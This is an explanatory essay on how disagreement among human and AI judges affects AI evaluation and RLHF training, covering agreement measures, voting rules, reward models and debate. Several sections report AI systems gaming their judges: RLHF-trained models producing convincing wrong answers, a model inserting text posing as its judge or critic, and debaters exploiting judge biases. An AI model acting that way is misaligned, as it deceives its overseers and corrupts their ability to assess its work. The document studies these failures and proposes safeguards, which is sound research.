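If judges still disagree after all this, the overseer can check whether the same people keep taking the same side. Suppose the two pharmacists disagree on 20 answers, and the same one is stricter on 18 of them. If each were equally likely to be the stricter one, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in 2,500. With a larger panel, the overseer can look for groups of judges who vote alike on half of the items and see whether those groups predict the votes on the other half.

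Distinguishing indifference from firm disagreement requires each judge to rate several items. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with one comparison per person, a population that doesn't care either way looks the same as one split between two firmly opposed camps. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart.

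The search for stable groups of judges should come last, because judges can also vote together when they share a gap in knowledge. For example, four non-experts who have never heard of the warfarin interaction will consistently vote the same way until someone shows them the leaflet.

In HealthBench, few physicians were generally strict or lenient. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria explained 15.8%, which left nearly 82% unexplained. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest comes from slips and how much from physicians applying their own standards to particular cases.

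### Measuring agreement

The percentage of items on which judges agree can make them look more consistent than they are. Suppose two pairs of judges each rule on 100 answers, and the disagreements within each pair go equally in both directions:

| | Both approve | Both reject | Split | Agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 45 | 35 | 20 | 80% | 50.5% | 0.60 |
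| Second pair | 78 | 2 | 20 | 80% | 78.9% | 0.05 |

Each judge in the second pair approves 88 answers and rejects 12. By chance, both would approve 77.44% of answers (0.88²) and both would reject 1.44% (0.12²), for a total of 78.88%. Their kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888), or about 0.05. They have only two rejections in common, so they hardly agree about which answers are bad.

Pairs of real judges can also have similar raw agreement but different kappas. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), three people rated how relevant engineering documents were to a search. Two pairs of raters agreed on 76.7% and 77.2% of items, but their kappas were 0.51 and 0.36. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement for the first pair and 64% for the second.

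Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It would be 0.60 and 0.06 for the two pairs in the table. It can also handle larger panels, missing ratings, and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. Both measures are negative when judges agree less often than expected by chance.

Kappa can be low even when the judges are good. If two judges each classify 95% of safe answers and 95% of dangerous ones correctly, and their errors are independent, their kappa is 0.81 when half the answers are dangerous but 0.25 when only 2% are. An overseer should therefore be careful when comparing kappas from tasks with different proportions of bad answers.

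High agreement does not show that judges are accurate, either. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, reports 99.8% agreement between human raters. Agreement was this high because the criteria cover objective facts, such as a calculated value or a required field. Raters could agree just as well that the ibuprofen answer names a painkiller, gives tips on resting the joint and has a friendly tone. That would show that the criteria were clear, but the criteria would still have left out the risk of bleeding. Judges with the same mistaken beliefs will also agree, as Dooskin's A/B testers did.

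### How often experts agree about AI work

Experts agree much less when they judge the overall quality of AI work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experts compare finished work from 44 occupations, some by people and some by AI. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) had experts compare research reports written by AI. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for AI-generated product ideas based on patents. *MedSkillAudit* (2026) covers skills for AI agents that help with medical research.

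| Work judged | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 29,511 HealthBench cases (Borgohain and Mariathas) | 186 physicians, usually two per case | Unanimous on 77.5% |
| Work on 220 professional tasks (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Experts in each occupation | 71% |
| 10 pairs of research reports (Artiles and colleagues) | 50 experts, five per pair | 58% |
| 75 medical research skills (*MedSkillAudit*) | Two experts | Same rank for 37%, weighted kappa 0.27 |
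| 307 product ideas (Hirota and colleagues) | 4 to 12 specialists per field | Alpha often near zero |

The HealthBench figure looks high partly because physicians said the criterion was met 77% of the time. Two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is just under 0.4. It was also hard to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model using features such as length and wording scored 0.58, and one using the meaning of the text scored 0.49. An overseer probably needs at least two verdicts on a case to find out that it is contested.

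The GDPval experts compared pieces of work without knowing who had produced them. Each comparison took them over an hour on average, so haste is unlikely to explain their disagreement. They often considered style and appearance as well as correctness, so their standards could differ in more ways.

The 58% agreement on research reports is close to the 50% expected by chance, even though every expert had a graduate degree and either had verified computer science expertise or specialized in AI. The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten pairs. If one report in each pair was better, and the experts were equally accurate and made independent errors, each expert would have been right about 70% of the time and a majority of five about 84%. But if the experts valued different things in a report, there may have been no right answer. Each expert judged only one pair, so we can't tell from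 the study which explanation holds.

In the same study, an AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. A judge can exceed that 58% by usually siding with the majority, so the AI's higher figure does not show that it judged better than an expert. If every expert had to pick one report, a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched between 72% and 78% of the individual verdicts.

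The specialists who scored the product ideas had at least five years' experience in their field. They rated six qualities, including technical validity and market size, on four- or five-level scales. In language technology and materials chemistry, alpha ranged from −0.28 to 0.48, and seven of the twelve values were within 0.1 of zero. Alpha may have been low partly because specialists scored most qualities only for ideas that had passed an earlier screening, which left less variation among the ideas.

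Hirota and colleagues found more agreement on which ideas were above average, and took this as evidence that the specialists' standards differed in a structured way. Their measure divides the number of ideas both specialists picked by the number at least one of them picked, and it doesn't correct for chance. Two people who each picked half of the ideas at random would score about 0.33, and some of the reported scores are close to that.

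The two experts' scores in *MedSkillAudit* differed by 13.8 points on average. They had not calibrated their scoring on shared examples first, so unclear instructions may explain part of the gap.

### One label or a distribution

The best argument for merging the verdicts into one label is that someone eventually has to decide whether the chatbot may send an answer. Merging also removes many careless mistakes. In the study by Zhuge and colleagues, one expert's verdicts on one coding system differed from the final consensus on 24% of the requirements, while the majority's verdicts differed on 6%.

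*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) measures physicians against their colleagues' merged labels. Three chief physicians separately graded AI answers, and the researchers compared each physician's grades with the shared verdict of the other two. If those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided.

The main objection to merging verdicts into one label is that the label hides how close the vote was. An answer that judges approve by 51 to 49 gets the same label as one they approve by 99 to 1. If an AI system's verdict then differs from the label, the system may have made a mistake or sided with a large minority of physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest keeping the full distribution of verdicts so that researchers can tell these two cases apart.

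A distribution of judgments also lets people with different needs use the same data. A hospital could reject any answer that one judge in ten called dangerous, while a medical library might set a higher threshold. But a distribution doesn't show who disagreed or why, so the hospital can't tell whether that one judge was careless or was the only pharmacist on the panel.

Estimating the distribution of judgments accurately also takes many judges. About 94% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two graders, which is far too few. If 10% of all physicians would reject an answer, two graders will split on it 18% of the time. When judges are evenly divided, estimating the share on each side to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 judges per item.

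### Predicting how chosen judges would vote

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) handles disagreement by predicting how particular people would vote. The study used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model learns from the text, each person's past ratings and the groups that person belongs to. The user then specifies the makeup of a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men, and can choose a different makeup for each topic. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

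On new comments, jury learning's predictions were off by an average of 0.61 points per person, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gave the same answer for everyone. Predicting from people's groups alone reduced the error only to 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. The standard classifier was also much less accurate for some groups, with an average error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced those errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

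The researchers asked moderators of online communities to choose juries and analysed the choices of 16 of them. The moderators' juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, especially on comments the raters had disagreed about.

The best argument for this approach is that every classifier reflects some people's judgment, and a jury makes the choice of people visible. But Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could choose a biased jury, that the model may misrepresent minorities, and that a company could use the jury to avoid responsibility for its decisions. The simulated jurors also can't examine new evidence. If a new study on paracetamol came out, a real pharmacist could read it and change their verdict, but the model would still base its prediction on the pharmacist's past verdicts.

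Hirota and colleagues compared pooled and personalised AI judges on the product ideas. Both were given up to nine examples of human scores. The personalised judge's examples came from the specialist it was meant to match, while the pooled judge's came from other specialists. Personalised judges usually came closer to that specialist's scores. For example, their picks of above-average ideas overlapped more with the specialist's on technical validity (0.71 against 0.59) and on four of the other five qualities.

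The exception was innovativeness, where the pooled judge did better (0.76 against 0.72). This was also one of the qualities on which the specialists agreed most, so pooling may work well when people share a standard. Personalisation helped another AI model, GPT-5 mini, most on user need and market size, but made it worse on competitive advantage.

These results show that many specialists have consistent standards of their own, which the personalised judge can copy. The main objection is that it will also copy a specialist's blind spots. A personalised judge based on someone who doesn't know about the warfarin interaction would approve the ibuprofen answer, and this mistake would count as a success because it matches that person's judgment.

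### Disagreement as a question of fair choice

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should treat conflicting judgments as a problem of collective choice. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, asks who should take part, what they should vote on and how to count the votes. One example in the paper has 23 voters ranking three options. Suppose they are judges, and the options are to send the patient to a clinic (A), to name a safe painkiller without a dose (B), or to give both the name and the dose (C):

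| Judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules choose three different winners:

- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A.
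- Ranked pairs compares two options at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The rule breaks this circle by ignoring the narrowest result, A's win over B, which makes B the winner.

Qualified judges can disagree without any of them being mistaken. The best argument for the social choice view is that the overseer cannot avoid choosing a rule for combining their judgments, and should therefore choose it openly. Halpern and colleagues show that standard training on human comparisons already applies such a rule. Under idealised conditions, it ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, which orders them by their average rank across judges. If developers first reduce each comparison to a majority label, the ranking depends instead on how many other answers each answer beats in a head-to-head majority vote. An answer that 51% of judges rank first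 and 49% rank last can win under the majority rule and lose under the Borda count.

The main objection is that social choice theory cannot establish which rule is best. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no one person dictates the result and that the group's order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two. Every rule therefore violates at least one condition, and people may disagree about which one to give up.

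People can also vote dishonestly to get their way. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people would honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, an average of 5. The first person can lower the average to 4 by rating the response 0 instead. The median stays at 6 either way, so using it removes the incentive to exaggerate in this case.

Developers could sometimes avoid having to make a single decision by offering several AI systems, such as a cautious medical chatbot and a more forthcoming one. That would not work for a government that needs one system for everybody. Conitzer and colleagues also warn that systems with different goals could conflict with each other.

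### Why reliability weights suit facts better than values

Weighting judges by reliability makes sense for questions of fact, where a vote from a judge with a better record is stronger evidence. If a question has no true answer, a reliability score based on agreement measures only how often the judge sides with the majority.

Suppose ten pharmacists judge 100 answers and agree on all the facts, but 30 of the answers depend on whether a chatbot should discuss doses. Seven think it should not, and three think it should. The three match the majority on only 70 answers, so a statistical model of reliability could rate them as 70% reliable and the other seven as, say, 97%. Log-odds weighting would then give each of the three a weight of 0.85 and each of the seven a weight of 3.48.

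Later, the panel votes on whether the chatbot should tell patients about rare side effects. Three of the seven join the minority, giving that side six of the ten votes. But those six judges have a total weight of 13.0, compared with 13.9 for the other four, so they lose. The original minority has lost influence over an unrelated question even though it made no mistakes.

Weights of this kind also violate anonymity, the basic democratic principle that the result should stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues think there may be good reasons to violate it in AI development, for example when some judges have more experience, and they leave open whether democratic norms should apply.

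A minority that holds out may be mistaken about a fact rather than defending a legitimate value. If the three pharmacists approved an answer because they did not know that paracetamol can affect warfarin, the overseer should show them the evidence or give their votes less weight. The overseer therefore has to find out why the judges disagree before choosing a method.

Many disputes contain both kinds of question, and the overseer can separate them. The pharmacists could first estimate how likely the advice is to cause serious bleeding, with more weight given to those with better records. A group that includes patients could then decide, with equal votes, how much risk is acceptable in return for a useful answer. Knowing more about bleeding makes a pharmacist better at estimating the risk, but it doesn't entitle them to a greater say in how much risk patients should accept.

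## When a model is trained to please the panel

When developers train a model on a panel's verdicts, they change the answers that the panel will see next. Training makes whatever the panel approves more common, including anything it approves by mistake. The panel's accuracy on the current model's answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the trained model's answers.

### How training finds a blind spot

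Suppose a panel approves 90% of sound medical answers and rejects 90% of answers with ordinary faults. None of its members has heard of the warfarin interaction, and they approve 99% of the friendly answers that overlook it. They approve sound answers less often because those often contain off-putting warnings. At the start, 80% of the chatbot's answers are sound, 19% have ordinary faults and 1% overlook the interaction. In each round of training, the developers discard the answers that the panel rejects and train the chatbot to produce each kind of answer in the same proportion as among the approved ones.

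| Rounds of training | Sound answers | Ordinary faults | Interaction overlooked | Panel approves | Panel's verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 75% | 89% |
| 10 | 97% | 0% | 3% | 90% | 87% |
| 25 | 88% | 0% | 12% | 91% | 79% |
| 50 | 41% | 0% | 59% | 95% | 37% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 99% | 2% |

Training removes the ordinary faults almost at once, and the share of sound answers peaks at 98% after three rounds. After that, the ratio of dangerous to sound answers grows by about 10% each round (0.99 / 0.90), while the panel's approval keeps rising. An overseer who watched only the approval rate would think the chatbot was still improving.

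A test before training would barely have revealed the problem. Only about ten in every 1,000 of the original answers overlook the interaction, so a panel that rejected nine of those ten would score 90% overall instead of 89%.

Real training is more complicated, but it still favours any kind of bad answer that the panel approves more often than good ones. If these judges had approved only 85% of the answers that overlook warfarin, training would gradually have removed those answers, even though the panel would still have been wrong about most of them. Random mistakes do less harm because they don't favour one kind of answer over another.

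### What a reward model learns from mixed judges

In practice, some judges will know about a problem that others miss. Developers usually pool all the judges' comparisons and train the reward model without data on who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the verdicts but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that when there is hidden context, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, as described earlier, so an answer's score depends on the average share of judges who prefer it to each alternative.

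This is because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its real one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

In a hypothetical panel, ten judges compare three answers to the question about the sore knee. Answer A curtly recommends paracetamol and warns about warfarin. Answers B and C recommend ibuprofen, but B is clear and C rambles. Six judges know that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin and rank the answers A, B, C. The other four don't, and rank them B, C, A.

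| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model puts B first, although six of the ten judges know it is dangerous and prefer A. B wins because everyone agrees it is better written than C. Without C in the data, A would win 60% to 40%. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that in RLHF the range of possible outputs is vast and the model changes during training. The trained model could therefore produce more answers like C and change which answer wins.

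The six informed judges could make A win by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A in first place. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count gives judges this incentive to misreport their preferences.

Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake. In an example from the same paper, most customers of a college admissions chatbot come from richer families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and minus one point to each of the others. Including it is then worth 1.2 points to the average student, but an answer that includes it loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. An overseer who cares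 about rare but serious harm should therefore ask judges to rate how serious a fault is, as well as to choose the answer they prefer.

The researchers' own remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores instead of a single score for each answer. A wide range suggests that judges disagreed or applied different standards. They tested this on comparisons that raters had made partly for helpfulness and partly for harmlessness, and used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response to a safe one for 25% of the prompts. One version of the new model did so for 13% when the researchers scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the standard model.

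Scoring contested answers cautiously would not settle the painkiller example, because judges disagree about both A and B. Recording who made each comparison would help more, since the developers could then give the informed judges more weight on questions about drugs. Neither method can detect a blind spot that every judge shares, because the judges would not disagree.

### Choosing whom to ask during training

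Developers can also choose which judge to ask about each comparison, which Rachel Freedman and colleagues call active teacher selection. The value of this approach depends on how much each judge's verdict costs and how much it reveals about the question.

Suppose the developers want to be at least 95% sure which of two answers about a drug is safer. They keep asking judges until one answer leads by enough votes. If pharmacists are right 90% of the time and make independent errors, a lead of two votes is enough, which takes 2.4 verdicts on average. Non-experts who are right 60% of the time need a lead of eight votes, which takes about 37 verdicts. The pharmacists are the better choice unless they charge more than about 15 times as much per verdict. If the question is which answer is easier to read, and both groups are right 80% of the time, the developers should ask whoever is cheaper.

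This comparison flatters the non-experts, because it assumes that they don't share any misconceptions about drugs.

However, a judge who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. A judge who always picks the better answer gives the same verdict whether the difference is trivial or life-threatening. A fallible judge will probably make fewer mistakes when the difference is large, so its size can be estimated from repeated verdicts. Standard reward models rely on mistakes becoming rarer as the difference grows. This pattern breaks down when judges make systematic mistakes, as they do when a dangerous answer is also the friendlier one.

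The developers also have to decide which comparisons to send to an expert. Answers for which the reward model predicts a wide range of scores are obvious candidates. The developers should also send the answers with the highest scores, even if the predicted range is narrow, because training will produce more answers like them.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The best-known evidence that RLHF can exploit real people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, without knowing whether the model had been through RLHF. The 35 who judged answers about the passages were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and had three minutes per question. The ten who judged programs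 were students with experience in the programming language, and had ten minutes.

After RLHF, people approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly any more correct. These are the shares of wrong outputs that people approved:

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, with a reward model trained on verdicts about similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
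| Passages, with a reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The wrong answers about passages had become more consistent and offered more plausible evidence, some of it invented. Faulty programs had become harder to read and more likely to pass the tests people wrote for them.

Between 71% and 90% of the judges made more mistakes after RLHF, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible judges do not explain the result. The judges did not put in less effort either. The problem came from the flawed reward. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

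The study used models far weaker than today's. It also gave judges only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which is not enough time to read it carefully. Wen and colleagues did not compare judges of different ability, so the results don't show whether experts would have resisted better. In the programming task, the reward came from an automated imitation of human checking rather than actual human verdicts, although the imitation agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other.

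AI judges have a similar weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, finds that training a model on its own verdicts fails because the model's verdict on an answer it has just read is not a reliable guide to whether the answer is correct.

### Slanted arguments in detective stories

Debate should make exploitation harder, because an opponent can point out the trick. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 people read one debate between two AI systems about a detective story and chose which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a common bias, such as a preference for long speeches or technical language. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

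The slanted side gained 8.6 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. The four kinds of slant had similar effects, of 7 to 11 points, but there were too few judges to confirm any one effect separately. As mentioned earlier, self-reported expertise did not make judges in this experiment more accurate, so an overseer could not have solved the problem by picking the people who claimed the most relevant experience.

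Recognising the slant might help people resist it. People who correctly identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But only 30% identified it, and they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Focusing on evidence looks more promising. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether a checklist directing judges to the evidence would make them more accurate. It might not, because people who look for physical evidence without prompting may be better at detective stories anyway.

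Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63% against 41%). The researchers interpret this as an effect of speaking order, but they used only four stories and kept the same order within each one, so the difference could be because two of the stories were easier.

The AI systems slanted their arguments because the researchers told them to, so the study does not show that training would produce the same tactics. But the researchers kept only slanted debates that shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI models and shifted none the other way. This selection is a mild version of what training does, and the arguments selected to influence AI judges also influenced people.

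### Can a diverse jury prevent judge hacking?

Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries may reduce the risk. An argument that exploits one person's prejudice may fail with someone who doesn't share it.

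A diverse panel makes it harder for a model to find bad answers that win approval, but its main weakness is that it does not prevent this. Suppose each of five judges would wrongly approve 10% of all possible bad answers, and these sets of answers are unrelated. Only about 0.9% of bad answers would then win a majority, about a twelfth of the share that would fool a single judge. A developer who checked a few dozen bad answers would probably find none that got through. But a training run that tried 1,000 different bad answers would find about nine that did, and the panel would reward them.

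The calculation also assumes that the judges' blind spots are unrelated. If they share a weakness, voting can make errors more likely. The people in the first row of the table from Wen and colleagues approved 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards. If each wrong answer had the same chance of approval and the judges erred independently, a majority vote of five would have approved fewer wrong answers than a single judge before training (33%) but more after it (77%).

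Errors easily persist in panels of AI judges. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible panel of three from its five best AI judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (89.55%), because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, when most members of a panel of identical AI judges started with a false belief, the panel kept it, and adding more judges did not help.

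Averaging ratings also lets a single corrupted judge distort the result without limit, as *RoPoLL* shows for AI panels. A more robust method can tolerate corruption in up to half of the panel. Like the median in the earlier example of a dishonest rating, it protects the panel from a minority of bad judges, but not from a weakness that most of the judges share.

No study has yet directly tested the jury proposal under training. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters fixed statements to defend, so they measured how juries perform on typical arguments. They acknowledge that this does not cover the worst case, in which an AI system can search for the claims a particular jury is most likely to get wrong.

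### Training with debate

In 2026, several research teams tested debate as a source of rewards, using AI judges instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker, fixed AI judge. The judge saw only the model's solution in the comparison condition, but in debate it also saw a critique from a second copy of the model, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

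Without a critic, the model's rewards rose while the accuracy of its answers fell, much as in the example about warfarin. The model began adding comments to its solutions that posed as the judge's or a critic's. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak, so developers without an answer key would not have had to guess when to stop training.

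Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to believe. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers believe that without such restrictions, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking. They describe another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

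Instructions to be honest did not help much either. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured attacking them, and these critics became just as adversarial as the others. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, as RLHF often does with people, led to faster hacking than showing one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether an AI judge's verdicts would make accurate rewards for work on code and logic puzzles, but did not train a model. In the three pairs of models where a critic helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Reducing wrong approvals is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

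It is less clear which judges benefit. The paper found that a judge's ability to solve the problems did not predict whether a critic would help. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later update with an added mathematics test, reports that debate helps once the judge is above a capability threshold. That would fit Irving and Askell's conjecture that debate amplifies good judges, but results from a handful of AI model pairs cannot show where the threshold would be for people.

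Updating the judge may provide some of the benefits of debate. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes experiments with AI judges of images. When the judge stayed the same, its accuracy fell with consultancy as the AI systems became more capable, but held steady with debate. When the researchers trained the judge on the arguments it was facing, the two protocols did about equally well. Human judges can also learn if someone tells them which answers fooled them.

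### Safeguards during training

The most useful safeguard is a group of expert judges whose verdicts never enter the training data. At regular intervals, the overseer gives them a random sample of recent answers that the panel approved, with enough time and reference material to check each one. In the warfarin example, 4% of the approved answers were unsound before training and 13% after 25 rounds, while the panel's approval rate rose from 75% to 91%. Suppose the experts check 200 approved answers each time and the overseer pauses training if they reject 15 or more. If the experts make no mistakes, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 1% of checks while the unsound share was still 4%, and would catch the rise to 13% about 99% of the time.

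The overseer should plot expert accuracy and panel approval on the same chart. If both rise, training is probably working. If approval rises while accuracy stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting the panel, and the developers should go back to an earlier version and collect new verdicts on the answers that fooled the panel. The overseer should also record how long judges spend on each answer and how much they write, since the AI judge in the DeepMind experiment wrote less and less as the model learned to exploit it.

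Random samples are slow to reveal a rare problem, so the experts should also review the answers that training would favor. Before a training run, developers can generate 100 answers to each question and send the experts the one with the highest reward. If a dangerous kind of answer makes up 1% of the output but earns the highest reward, the experts will see it for about 63% of the questions where it can occur.

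Rotating judges removes the reward for exploiting one panel's weaknesses. Suppose a second panel took over every other round of the warfarin example and rejected 90% of the answers that overlook the interaction. The share of these answers relative to sound ones would fall by 88% every two rounds, instead of rising by 21%. The second panel must include people with different knowledge, such as nurses from a clinic for patients on blood thinners, because swapping one group of non-experts for another would change very little.

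The experts can easily lose their independence. If developers train 20 versions of a model and release the one the experts like best, they have started selecting for answers that please the experts. The overseer should therefore keep a few experts for the final check only, and give them some questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's opinion. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model can be misled as their judges were, and a pharmacist with three minutes per answer may be misled too.
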